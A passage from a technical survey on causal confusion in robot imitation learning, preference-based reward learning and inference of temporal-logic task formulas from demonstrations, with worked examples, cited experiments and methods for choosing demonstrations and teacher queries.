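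In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. The correction raised this to 95%, but the version with the extra input succeeded in only 40%. Guo and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to plain cloning, however much data there is. It can still succeed, since cloning can work with enough good data. Whichever name people prefer, they consider the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

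### Rewards learned from preferences

A learned reward is closer to a task formula than a cloned policy is, because it also judges behaviour and leaves the choice of actions to another program. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from comparisons between runs. The reward r of a run is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and the model assumes that

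P(run B preferred to run A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

They generated 324 runs for each task, ranging from expert to random behaviour, and used the true reward to label the better run in each of the 52,326 pairs. They then trained a network to predict these preferences and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. They also trained one policy to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true reward.

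| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the problem was in the rewards, not in the training of the policies. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, and along that path, moving closer to the mouth is the same as moving further in one direction. The network learned to reward the direction, so the robot could increase its reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

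Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because that task depends on the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a case that closely resembles the red mug, in which an agent must fetch a key and most keys in training are yellow. Their method selects the most informative recorded runs for a person to rank. It raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task where the agent had to cross lava. In the key task the return rose only from 10.6 to 11.5, well within the variation between training runs. The person can rank only runs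 that are already in the dataset, which limits the information the rankings can provide about keys of other colours.

### What formulas have in common with policies and rewards

In each of these cases, a model can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong. The driving policy predicts the recordings almost without error, and every kitchen demonstration satisfies F red. Held-out demonstrations with the same red mug don't reveal the mistake either, because they also satisfy F red.

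Extra features can do harm in both settings. Without the proposition *red*, the learner could not have produced F red, just as the network with the masked dashboard could not rely on the brake light. But removing features can also do harm. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food, success in one version of the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. In the scratching task, performance improved greatly when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched properly. That input corresponds to a proposition in formula learning, so well-chosen propositions can prevent some of the confusion that arises from raw measurements.

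The causal definition also applies to formulas, with the teacher's verdict on a run in place of the expert's action. *Red* matters to the task if changing only the mug's colour would change the verdict. We can't tell from the kitchen recordings whether it would, because *mug* and *red* are coinciding propositions there.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A cloned policy is scored on each moment separately, so a rule that fails only at the one moment that matters can still score 99%. A temporal logic formula applies to the whole run. The copycat's rule would include the clause G (brake → X brake), which means that whenever the car is braking, it also brakes at the next moment. Every recording in which the driver sets off from a red light violates this clause, so a formula learner would reject it. Learning formulas therefore protects well against shortcuts that are right most of the time,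 but not against those that hold throughout every run.

The correlations also have different origins. The brake light misleads because the policy's own actions switch it on, whereas the correlations in the kitchen example come from the scene and the teacher's habits. They need no feedback loop, and the error in the formula does not grow as the run gets longer. But this difference does not cleanly separate the two fields. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes cloned policies that rely on irrelevant surroundings and fail when the scene changes slightly, which is much the same problem as the red mug.

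Without a feedback loop, the error is also harder to notice. A car that relies on its brake light drives badly even on the roads where the expert recorded the data, while a robot that has learned F red may fail only outside the teacher's kitchen. When the robot fails, it behaves more like Tien's feeding robot than like the car, because its planner may satisfy the formula in a way the teacher never showed, such as picking up the red bowl.

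One clear advantage of formulas is that a person can list and read the candidates. The kitchen demonstrations fit 24 formulas built from the clauses considered, and a teacher who saw F red among them could object at once. De Haan's subsets can be listed too, but each corresponds to a neural network whose behaviour is hard to predict without running it. Given two formulas, a program can find a run that satisfies one and violates the other before any robot moves. This advantage shrinks when many propositions coincide and the list becomes too long to read, or when a learned detector gives a proposition the wrong meaning.

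### Which remedies carry over

The simplest remedy is to leave out the misleading input. In a simulated maze from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind disturbs a walking robot's compass. Policies that use the compass turn into walls when the wind changes, while those that ignore it learn to navigate by other measurements. A designer can likewise delete *red* from the list of propositions, but must know in advance that colour is irrelevant. If the designer deletes *mug* by mistake, F red becomes the best formula available.

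Giving more weight to rare situations works only if the demonstrations contain them, so it can't help if no run includes a blue mug or a red bowl. Wen's method of hiding the previous action has no direct counterpart in formula inference, since a formula does not predict actions. The remedy in *BPP* is closer to formula inference. A vision-language model picks out a few important moments, such as each button press, and the policy sees only those. A trace that starts a new entry only when a label changes already compresses a recording in this way. Both depend on someone choosing the right events to record.

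Trial runs can help a formula learner if something other than the learned formula judges the result, and if the candidate formulas lead to different behaviour where the robot tries them. A robot that checks its own work against F red will always accept the red bowl. De Haan's policies met the second condition without any change of scene, since a policy that relied on the previous action soon performed badly. In a kitchen where the only red object is the mug, robots with F mug and F red do the same thing, so no number of trials can tell the two formulas apart. A false precedence clause is easier to test there, because the robot can visit the shelf first and find out whether the teacher accepts the result.

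Expert queries carry over best to formula learning. De Haan's program looks for situations in which its policies disagree, and the expert says what to do in them. A formula learner can construct a run on which its candidates disagree, and the teacher can say whether that run would count as a success. Judging a run is often easier than choosing the right action at a given moment. The run can also be hypothetical, so the teacher can judge one that involves a blue mug in a kitchen that has never had one.

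## Choosing demonstrations that separate the propositions

A teacher can choose demonstrations that are less ambiguous instead of waiting for the learner to ask about a doubtful run. If φ is the true formula and ψ is a rival, a separating demonstration is a correct run that satisfies φ and violates ψ. A run with a blue mug separates F mug from F red if the robot never holds anything red. If the robot carries the blue mug first and a red bowl later, the run satisfies both formulas and does not separate them.

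Correct demonstrations cannot rule out some rival formulas. If the task is F mug, every correct run also satisfies F (mug or red), because the first formula implies the second. Only a failed run with a red bowl can refute F (mug or red).

Even when a separating demonstration exists, the teacher may be reluctant to give it. Suppose the task forbids slippery floors and the learner has also adopted G (not wet). To refute the extra clause, the teacher has to send the robot across a wet floor that has good grip.

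### Changing every irrelevant feature at once

Suppose a learner can join requirements only with "and". The first demonstration uses a red ceramic mug from the left-hand counter, so the learner may require any of these three features. The second uses a blue steel mug from the right-hand counter, which violates every formula that requires any of them. With 20 irrelevant features, there would be over a million sets of extra requirements, but one demonstration that changes all 20 features would rule out every set.

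The teacher needs two runs, with mugs of different colours, because every mug has some colour. A single run with a blue mug leaves F blue consistent with the demonstration. Two colours are enough, however many colours mugs come in.

Varying irrelevant features at random takes more runs to separate the propositions than choosing the demonstrations deliberately. If each of m irrelevant features is independently present in each run with probability 1/2, the expected number present in all n runs is m/2ⁿ. For 20 features, that is 5 after two runs, 0.6 after five and 0.02 after ten.

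The two chosen runs still fit F mug and looser formulas such as "true". Preferring restrictive formulas now gives the right answer, because no formula with a spurious clause still fits the runs.

A few demonstrations are no longer enough if the learner may use "or". F (red or blue) fits both runs. A run with a green mug refutes it, but F (red or blue or green) fits all three. Once the list contains every colour that mugs come in, no successful run can refute the formula. The preference for restrictive formulas is again a problem, because it favours F (mug and (red or blue)), which fits the first two runs and is stricter than F mug.

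Suppose the learner can combine the four propositions *mug*, *red*, *ceramic* and *handle* in any way inside a single F. There are eight kinds of mug, and the teacher needs a separate successful run for each. For example, a formula might accept every mug except blue steel ones without a handle, and only a successful run with that kind of mug and no other can refute it. A single failed run in which the robot picks up each kind of non-mug in turn shows that none of those objects satisfies the condition. The teacher therefore needs nine runs to single out F mug, compared with two when the learner could only use "and".

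### The fewest runs that free the order of steps

A single run cannot violate both "A before B" and "B before A", so a task with any freedom in its order needs at least two demonstrations. Under the counterexample rule, the learner keeps the intersection of the observed sequences, meaning the orders that all runs share. The teacher therefore needs the smallest set of correct sequences whose intersection contains only the required orders. The size of that set is the order dimension of the task's partial order, a quantity that Dushnik and Miller first studied in 1941.

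Suppose steps 1, 3 and 5 must come in that order, while steps 2 and 4 can come at any time. The task has 20 correct sequences, but two are enough:

- 2-4-1-3-5
- 1-3-5-4-2

The five steps form ten pairs. The three required pairs have the same order in both sequences, and the seven free pairs have opposite orders. If the teacher instead picked sequences at random from the 20, the expected number of false orders would be 4 after two runs, 1.1 after five and 0.2 after ten.

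The teacher can build the second sequence by always doing the available step that came latest in the first run. If the task has no required orders, this reverses the first run. In the table-setting test of Pardowitz and colleagues, the fourth run was the reverse of the first, so those two runs alone would have removed all three false orders.

Some tasks need more than two runs. Suppose a robot slices cheese, ham and tomato and makes three sandwiches, each with a different pair of fillings. To show that the ham and tomato sandwich doesn't need cheese, the robot must make it before slicing the cheese. The ham is already sliced by then, and the other two sandwiches need cheese, so the same run cannot also show that the cheese and tomato sandwich doesn't need ham. Each sandwich needs its own run, so the dimension is three. With n fillings and n sandwiches that each leave out a different filling,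 the dimension is n. A program can quickly check whether two runs are enough for a task, but checking whether k runs are enough is NP-complete for any fixed k of three or more.

The same two runs can vary both the order and the objects. In the kitchen example, the teacher's two demonstrations left 24 formulas. These two would have done better:

- Trace 1: {}, {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}, {mug, red, shelf}
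- Trace 2: {}, {shelf}, {sink}, {mug}

The second trace violates F red and reverses the order of events in the first. Only F mug, F sink and F shelf remain from the clauses in that example, and together they form the true formula.

A minimal set of demonstrations has no redundancy, so one misread event can leave a false order in place. A large set can still lack the necessary variety. The existing dataset that Röfer and colleagues used has 25 demonstrations of each short task, but for some tasks the recordings varied so little that an alternative order was unlikely or impossible to observe.

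### Formulas that no finite set of traces can single out

So far the learner has chosen from a limited list of formulas. With a richer language, even a teacher who may show any number of good and bad runs can fail. ten Cate and colleagues give an example, which they take from Fortin and colleagues, that fits the task of bringing a mug to the sink, F (mug and sink). Its rivals have the form

F (mug and F (sink and F (mug and F (sink and …)))).

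Such a rival requires the robot to hold the mug, then be at the sink, then hold the mug, and so on, where each step may occur at the same moment as the one before. If the robot holds the mug at the sink even once, that moment satisfies every rival, however deeply nested, so no successful run can separate them from the task.

Failed runs rule out only some of the rivals. In a failed run, the robot never has the mug at the sink, but it may alternate between holding the mug and being at the sink. A failed run with 50 moments can satisfy at most 50 levels of nesting, so a rival with 51 levels rejects it, as the true formula does. For any finite set of runs the teacher provides, some sufficiently deep rival fits them all.

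ten Cate and colleagues determine which languages avoid this problem when there are at least two propositions. In their list, "strict F" means "at some later moment", excluding the present. A finite set of labelled finite traces can single out every formula if the language uses only operators from one of these sets:

- strict F, X, "and", true
- F, "or", true, false
- F, "not", true, false
- F, strict F, X, true
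- X, "not"
- strict F, "not"

Every other language with a temporal operator contains formulas that no such set can single out. Such languages include every language with U, and every language that combines a temporal operator with all three of "and", "or" and "not". F with "and" also has such formulas, but strict F with "and" does not, because a successful run can then rule out rival formulas. For example, a run that ends when the robot brings the mug to the sink violates any rival that requires a later moment.

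None of the six sets covers the template of Shah and colleagues, which avoids the problem only because its list of clauses is finite. Limiting formula size helps in the same way, but the failed runs must be long enough to rule out the deepest competing formulas within the limit.

A single failed run in which the robot alternated between the mug and the sink forever would refute all the rivals. No robot can perform an infinite run, but a teacher could describe it with a pattern. Ten Cate and colleagues call such patterns schematic examples and prove that they can single out every formula built from strict F, "and", "or", true and false. For F (mug and sink), two patterns are enough. One marks all runs in which both propositions are true at the same moment as correct, and the other marks all remaining runs as failures. But together these patterns cover every finite run, so a user who can write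 them has nearly written the formula.

A weaker guarantee also covers all of LTL, provided the teacher knows how the learner works. Suppose the learner tries formulas in a fixed order, from short to long, and returns the first one that fits the examples. Only finitely many formulas come before the true one, and the teacher can rule out each one that differs from it in meaning with a single labelled trace. Further correctly labelled traces will not change the answer. The same examples may fail with a learner that searches in a different order.

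### Why features must vary independently

A neural policy has no list of clauses for a teacher to refute, so the teacher has to choose demonstrations that change the statistics of the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies that follow written instructions and learn many tasks from pooled datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three of these policies tried to pick up a can of cola, a task that occurred only in a different part of their training data. Xing and colleagues attribute such errors to shortcuts, task-irrelevant features such as the camera's viewpoint that predicted the right action in training.

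Let u be a task-relevant factor, such as the instruction, and v an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure their correlation by the normalised mutual information

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

I(u, v) is the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other, and H is a factor's entropy, which measures how much it varies. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

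Now consider a dataset that consists of two equally large parts. Within each part, u and v are independent, but the two parts have no instruction and no viewpoint in common. Then

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies of u and v within the two parts. The formula follows because either factor reveals which part a run comes from, and this one bit is all it reveals about the other factor. H(u) and H(v) are each one bit plus the average entropy within the parts.

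| Equally common values of each factor in each part | C | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.20 |

Adding variety within the parts lowers the ratio, but I(u, v) remains one bit, so a policy can still infer from the viewpoint which half of the instructions the current one comes from.

Overlap between the parts reduces the shared information itself. Let S be the total probability, added up over both factors and both parts, of the values that occur in both parts. S ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, and the bound is

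Ī(u, v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − S).

With C = 8, half overlap (S = 2) lowers the bound from 0.33 to 0.20, and complete overlap lowers it to zero. This bound holds only if the shared values are equally common in both parts. Suppose that in one kitchen 90% of the objects are mugs and 90% are red, independently, while in the other both figures are 10%. The overlap is complete, so the bound is zero, but 41% of the pooled objects are red mugs, compared with 25% if colour and type were independent.

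Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation using demonstrations in two parts, each pairing a different range of viewpoints with a different set of object positions. They then swapped the pairings and measured how often each policy succeeded. More variety within the parts and smaller differences between them reduced the use of shortcuts in all three policies they tested, except that varying the object's position did not help the policy that received no instructions. They also noticed that policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the task, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that a policy is still using a shortcut.

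In another test, they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success in the swapped pairings fell to zero. The formula for Ī explains the drop. Ī is 0.46 when ten equally common tasks share two viewpoints, five to each, and 1 when each task has its own. It would have been 0 if they had filmed every task equally often from all ten viewpoints.

They also trained a real robot arm on two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. Then they added a third object and filmed it from both viewpoints.

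| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success in swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object helped even though each of the first two still appeared from only one viewpoint. If the four combinations were equally common, Ī fell from 1 to 0.4. This remedy relies on one network learning all three tasks. A formula learner that handles each task separately would not benefit from the third object, because every demonstration with the first object would still have the same viewpoint.

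Features must therefore vary independently, not just widely, if the learner can represent rules that link one feature to another, such as "red if on the left, blue if on the right". A network can represent such rules, and so can a formula with "or" and "not". A learner limited to "and" cannot, so after seeing a red mug on the left and then a blue mug on the right, it can infer that neither colour nor place matters, even though the two changed together.

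The recording schedule often introduces these correlations into datasets. Xing and colleagues found one dataset in which the background changed as people moved about the laboratory while the robot moved from one task to the next. In another, different tasks took place in different scenes. Alternating between tasks during a recording session would have prevented the first problem with little extra effort.

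### Editing recordings instead of making new ones

The last row of the table shows an easier remedy, data augmentation, which produces altered copies of existing recordings. A program generated the view from the other camera for every image. This removed most of the shortcut but worked less well than the third object. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes in the images, which lowered the shortcut score on a real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25.

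Augmentation doesn't reveal which features matter. A designer who recolours the mugs and keeps the label "success" has already decided that colour is irrelevant, just as if they had deleted *red* from the list of propositions. But augmentation can help train the detector for *mug*, since a recoloured mug is still a mug whatever the task requires.

### Varying where each run starts

Teachers can usually control how a run begins, even if they can't control everything that follows. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to find misleading inputs such as the brake light without asking the expert anything or needing a reward. They start each demonstration in a random state. For each observed feature, the program then looks for a state variable that meets two conditions:

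1. It is statistically related to the feature at the first moment.
2. It is statistically related to an action the expert takes within the next few moments.

If no state variable meets both conditions, the program hides the feature from the policy. The program checks only the initial state because almost all variables are later related through their shared past. Choosing the initial state at random also prevents any hidden cause from linking it to the feature.

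Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the program almost surely never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the causal relationships stay the same over time, that the expert uses only information about the underlying state and reacts to it within a known number of steps, and that the probability distributions meet a technical condition.

They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on an arm with two joints. The images contained a coloured square or a moving dot that showed the previous action. On both tasks, hiding the features that the program selected greatly improved on plain cloning. On the cart, it worked almost as well as covering the square by hand. On the arm, a gap remained, probably because the network meant to separate the images into features had mixed some of them together.

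The guarantee also requires the random starts to cover every possible state. If every mug in the kitchen is red, colour never varies, so the test finds no relationship and hides colour, even if the task requires a red mug.

Random starting positions can vary the order of steps with much less deliberate planning. A teacher who always visits the nearest place first will go first to the sink or the shelf, depending on which is closer. If each is equally likely to be closer, a few runs will usually show both orders. Random starts don't help if the teacher follows a fixed order, such as one on a recipe card.

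*EgoGuide* (2026) describes a system that guides people towards varied starting states while they record demonstrations without a robot. It also uses partial demonstrations, which begin in the middle of a task, because the later stages of complete runs often look alike. Partial demonstrations can cause errors in formula inference. If the recording begins after the visit to the sink, the trace violates F sink, and a learner that treats it as a complete run will drop a required clause. To prevent this, the trace needs to include the steps completed before recording began.

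### Planning a collection and counting its cost

A plan can vary many things and still leave one important feature constant. To teach a robot to pick up a bottle, the protocol in *SEVO* (2026) varies the background and lighting, adds distracting objects and has people walk through the scene. It also includes recordings without a bottle in which the arm stays still. The aim is to make the bottle and its highlighted appearance the only constant visual element. But the bottle hardly moves between recordings, so a policy could learn to reach for the same place whenever it detects a bottle.

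Covering every combination of features is rarely practical. With N features that have k values each, there are k^N combinations, but a plan that covers every individual value needs only about kN changes to the scene. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several such plans:

- **Diagonal** changes all features together, each time to values not used before.
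- **L** changes one feature at a time and returns to the original scene before changing another.
- **Stair** changes one feature at a time and keeps each change while moving on to the next.

In simulation, when only two features varied, all three plans generally did better than random combinations for the same number of changes. With five features, only Stair did substantially better than random. Diagonal is ideal for a learner that can only combine features with "and", because it changes every irrelevant feature at once, but these networks learned more from Stair's mixed combinations.

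Gao and colleagues then taught a real robot to put a fork in a container, varying five features with four values each, which gives 1,024 combinations. Each plan covered 16 combinations, with ten demonstrations of each. They also trained the policies on a large existing robot dataset, then tested each policy 40 times in two new kitchens. The policy trained with Stair succeeded 31 times and the one trained with L 24 times. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without deliberate variation succeeded once. The Stair policy never succeeded without the existing dataset, so a good plan did not remove the need for broad training data.

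Some features need more attention than others because policies are more likely to rely on them. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained six robot policies on data in which pairs of features, such as colour and object type, always occurred together. They then gave the policies impossible instructions, such as to grasp a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. When a policy followed one of the two features, it followed colour in 59% to 79% of cases, depending on the policy. If *mug* and *red* coincide in the training data, such policies are more likely to rely on *red* than on *mug*.

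Their collection plan resembles Stair but adds demonstrations for the features that policies tend to neglect, such as size and verbs. In a real task of choosing a bun by colour and position, 100 demonstrations collected this way led to success in 26 of 48 trials, compared with 18 for 100 random combinations. Using 200 random combinations led to 23 successes, although a difference of three trials could easily be chance. In one simulated test with verbs and sizes, however, the plan reached 51%, compared with 68% for random combinations.

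Extra recordings in the same scene soon stop helping. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews an experiment by Lin and colleagues with over 40,000 demonstrations. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of an environment and an object. A policy trained in 32 environments, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per pairing, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments. Objects and environments were perfectly correlated in training, but this does little harm if every environment shows the same task, because the environment then doesn't indicate what to do.

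Changing the scene also takes time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists setup, calibration, resets and rejected recordings among the costs of collection. Gao and colleagues count each change to a feature as one unit of effort, but they acknowledge that this is a rough measure. Swapping a fork takes seconds, while using a different table may mean moving the robot to another room.

*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to choose which demonstrations people should record next. The robot will work in someone's home, where only a few demonstrations are available, but people can record many more in a laboratory. A vision-language model suggests scenes and tasks, and people record some examples of each. The program then trains a policy and estimates how much each recording improves the policy's predictions on the home demonstrations. People record more of the most useful kind,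 and the vision-language model periodically suggests new kinds based on the results. In simulation and on real robots, this produced better policies than several other methods and than the choices of experienced roboticists.

The few demonstrations from the home determine which recordings count as useful. If the only mug in them is red, a policy that relies on colour predicts them perfectly, and the program is unlikely to request a blue one. Someone who knows the task still has to make sure these demonstrations include a mug of another colour.

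## Asking the teacher which facts matter

A teacher who plans demonstrations has to guess what the learner might confuse. A program can find many of these possible confusions by checking which propositions coincided in the demonstrations and which clauses no demonstration tested. It can then ask the teacher only about those.

### Finding the question to ask

A swap test finds doubtful clauses in four steps:

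1. Compare every pair of propositions at every moment of the demonstrations, and list the pairs that coincide.
2. In the learned formula φ, swap a listed proposition for its partner, or delete a clause. The resulting rival ψ still fits every successful demonstration.
3. Search for a feasible run on which φ and ψ disagree. A planner can do this by treating "φ and not ψ" as its goal, and then "ψ and not φ".
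4. Show the run to the teacher and ask whether it would count as a success.

The test is the counterpart, for formulas, of de Haan's expert queries.

In the kitchen example, the learned formula was F red and F sink and F shelf and ((not shelf) U sink). The only propositions that coincide are *mug* and *red*, and replacing *red* with *mug* gives a rival formula that contains F mug instead of F red. The planner can distinguish the two formulas with a blue mug or a red bowl. Each run in the table visits the sink and then the shelf, so it satisfies the rest of the formula with either object.

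| The robot holds only | F mug | F red | F mug and F red | F (mug or red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blue mug | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| A red bowl | Failure | Success | Failure | Success |

One question is enough to choose between F mug and F red. Two questions distinguish all four conditions, because each column has a different pair of answers.

Deleting the precedence clause leads the program to ask about a run that visits the shelf first. Deleting F sink leads to no question, because (not shelf) U sink already requires a visit to the sink. Once the teacher has rejected the precedence clause, deleting F sink changes the formula's meaning, and the program can ask about it. The program therefore has to repeat the test after each answer.

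Combining questions saves time only if the answer is yes. If the teacher accepts a run that uses a blue mug and visits the shelf first, the program can drop both spurious clauses at once, but a rejection doesn't show which change was wrong.

The search in step 3 needs a model of what can happen. If no possible run in the kitchen separates the two formulas, the program has to describe a hypothetical one. Someone must then specify which hypothetical changes make sense, or the program may ask about a robot that is at the sink but not in the kitchen.

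The number of questions depends on which conditions the learner can express. For the mug with four coinciding properties, if the learner can only require a single object to have some selection of those properties, four questions are enough to identify the required ones. Each is about an object that lacks just one property. If the learner can combine the properties with "and", "or" and "not", there are 16,384 possible conditions. Each answer can at best halve the list, so the worst case takes at least 14 questions.

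### Asking about the least certain run

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) use probabilities to choose questions instead of testing clauses one by one. Their robot assigns a probability to each candidate formula and updates these probabilities with the Bayesian method that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2018.

When no teacher is available, the robot has to act on this belief. It uses planning with uncertain specifications, which gives each run the score

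R = Σ P(φ) · r(φ),

where r(φ) is 1 if the run satisfies φ and −1 if it violates φ. The probability that the run is acceptable is then (1 + R)/2.

In one of their examples, two formulas both require the robot to place a bowl and never place a fork. The stricter formula, which has a probability of 0.3, also requires the robot to place a plate before the bowl.

| Run | Stricter formula (0.3) | Looser formula (0.7) | R | Probability acceptable |
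|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl only | Violated | Satisfied | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fork placed | Violated | Violated | −1 | 0 |

The robot places the plate first because that run satisfies both formulas, even though this step is probably unnecessary. A planner of this kind therefore over-constrains the task by following every doubtful requirement it can. This is cautious, but the robot never learns whether it could have skipped the plate.

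When a teacher is available, the robot performs the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. Here it places only the bowl. If the teacher accepts this, the looser formula becomes much more probable, and if not, the stricter one does. The robot would learn nothing from the other two runs, since each satisfies both formulas or neither.

This method depends on how well the belief reflects the real uncertainty. In the earlier example, the prior is combined with a complexity-based likelihood, and every satisfied clause doubles the odds. Under that model, the probability that a run with only a blue mug is acceptable is about 6% after two demonstrations with the red mug and 0.02% after ten, although the extra eight contained no information about colour. The robot will therefore ask about almost anything else before it asks about colour. Asking early helps, and so does a likelihood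 that doesn't reward extra clauses.

The program picks the most informative outcome from the formulas alone and only then plans a run that reaches it. It could therefore pick an outcome that the robot can't bring about, such as one that requires a blue mug in a kitchen without one.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in simulation with up to five waypoints and five threats. For each number of questions from one to six, they ran 200 trials, each with a newly sampled true formula. Three learners began with two demonstrations each. One then queried the teacher about the runs it was least certain about, another queried the teacher about runs made of random actions, and the third received more demonstrations instead. The total number of runs was the same for all three.

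The learner that asked about uncertain runs ended closest to the true formula, and its lead grew as it asked more questions. The learner that received only demonstrations became about equally confident but was more often wrong. The researchers suspect that repeated identical demonstrations strengthened its belief in an over-constrained formula.

In a user study, 27 people taught a robot arm to set a table with five objects. Each person gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. In one task, the robot had to place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, but could place the fork and knife at any time. In the other, the fork and knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden.

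The average similarity between the final belief and the true formula was 0.86, and the results section gives a median of 0.83. The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of 21 people on the first task and for two of six on the second. The robot then set the table correctly in every test run, but this is weak evidence against spurious clauses, because a robot that follows unnecessary requirements also sets the table correctly. Each object had its own proposition and action, so the study did not include a pair like *mug* and *red*.

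### Restricting the formula in advance

A user who knows what the formula should look like can constrain it before learning starts. Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS, a tool that accepts such constraints along with good and bad runs. The user can require the formula to mention a certain region, to have the form G φ with no temporal operators inside φ, or to use certain propositions as much as possible. In the kitchen, a user could forbid *red*, or forbid any U clause that connects the sink and the shelf.

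The user can also constrain the tool to keep as much of an existing formula as possible. In one example, a robot arm has to reach a green region and avoid a red one, and new demonstrations show that it should also visit a blue region. With this constraint, the tool returns the old formula plus F blue.

On 138 problems with such constraints, ATLAS found an acceptable formula for 113 within three minutes each. A tool that listed unconstrained formulas until one met the constraints solved 35, and one that accepted only simple templates solved 13. The researchers built these problems from their own use cases, so the comparison favours a tool that can express them. ATLAS can also list several formulas that meet the constraints, so a user can compare them.

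The user has to write the constraints in first-order logic, which the researchers admit is hard for non-experts. The user also has to foresee the confusion. Requiring *mug* is not enough, since "F mug and F red" also meets that constraint.

### Asking about a concept

A teacher can answer a general question, such as whether colour matters, instead of judging a run. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find such questions for policies that act on images. Its example is a robot that learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one.

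Their method begins after a failure:

1. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once in the same scene.
2. The program edits concepts in the image, such as an object's colour or shape, until the policy's actions match the demonstration. It looks for the smallest number of edits that works.
3. The user sees the failed run next to the successful run in the edited scene. This second run is a counterfactual, since it shows what the robot would have done if, say, the mug had been ceramic.
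4. The program asks whether the edited concept should matter. If the user says no, it makes copies of the demonstration with other values of the concept and trains the policy on them.

Users need this help because they rarely know what confused a policy. In a pilot with five people and no counterfactuals, nobody picked out the relevant concepts better than chance. In the main study, 20 participants each judged 12 tasks across three simulated environments. They named the cause of each failure after seeing only the failure, then again after seeing the counterfactual. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three environments. The gain was largest in the environment with the most options, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours.

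On tasks where the concept mattered, such as going to the blue object, participants correctly rejected the explanation that colour was irrelevant 79% of the time. The other 21% of answers would have taught the robot to ignore something the task required. The 79% figure does not cover tasks where the concept was irrelevant. The experimenters told participants the goal, so the study measured how well people apply a stated goal. People may find it harder to answer questions about a preference they have never put into words.

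A formula learner could use the same query without editing images, by deleting *red* from a trace and leaving *mug*. The method still needs a list of concepts to edit. As Peng and colleagues note, a user may want to allow blue and green but not red, which a yes or no about colour cannot express. The querying also begins only after someone notices a failure.

### Explaining the task in words

Most teachers would find it natural to explain what they are doing. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) presents Janaka, a tool that gives a language model both these explanations and the traces. The model proposes five LTL formulas, and Janaka scores how well each one fits the traces. If none fits well enough, Janaka replaces parts of the best formulas with blanks, and a constraint solver fills the blanks to improve the fit.

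In 17 case studies, 16 of the final formulas adequately expressed the intended meaning, and the repair step improved 12 of the model's proposals. The model produced hardly anything useful from traces alone, and the solver found no useful formula within the time limit when it started from an empty template. The results therefore depended heavily on the explanations. But the researchers wrote each explanation from the correct formula, so it was more precise than most teachers' would be.

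A better fit to the traces did not always mean a better formula. In one case, opening a door or window had to start a check for motion that continued until the system identified an intruder and later raised an alarm. The repair nearly tripled the formula's fitness score, but the human grade for its meaning fell from 3.75 to 2.5 out of 5. A system could satisfy the repaired formula by checking for motion forever. Newer language models would probably make better first proposals, but a repair step that maximises fit can still select a formula that describes a regularity in the traces instead of the rule that explains them.

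*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses language to specify what a reward learner should ignore. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In the paper, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers, including the positions of the mug and the laptop.

A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and returns a mask m, in which m_j is 1 if the jth number is relevant and 0 if it is not. During training, the program adds noise to one number at a time. It penalises the reward r for reacting to the irrelevant ones:

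penalty = Σ (1 − m_j) · |r(state with number j changed) − r(state)|.

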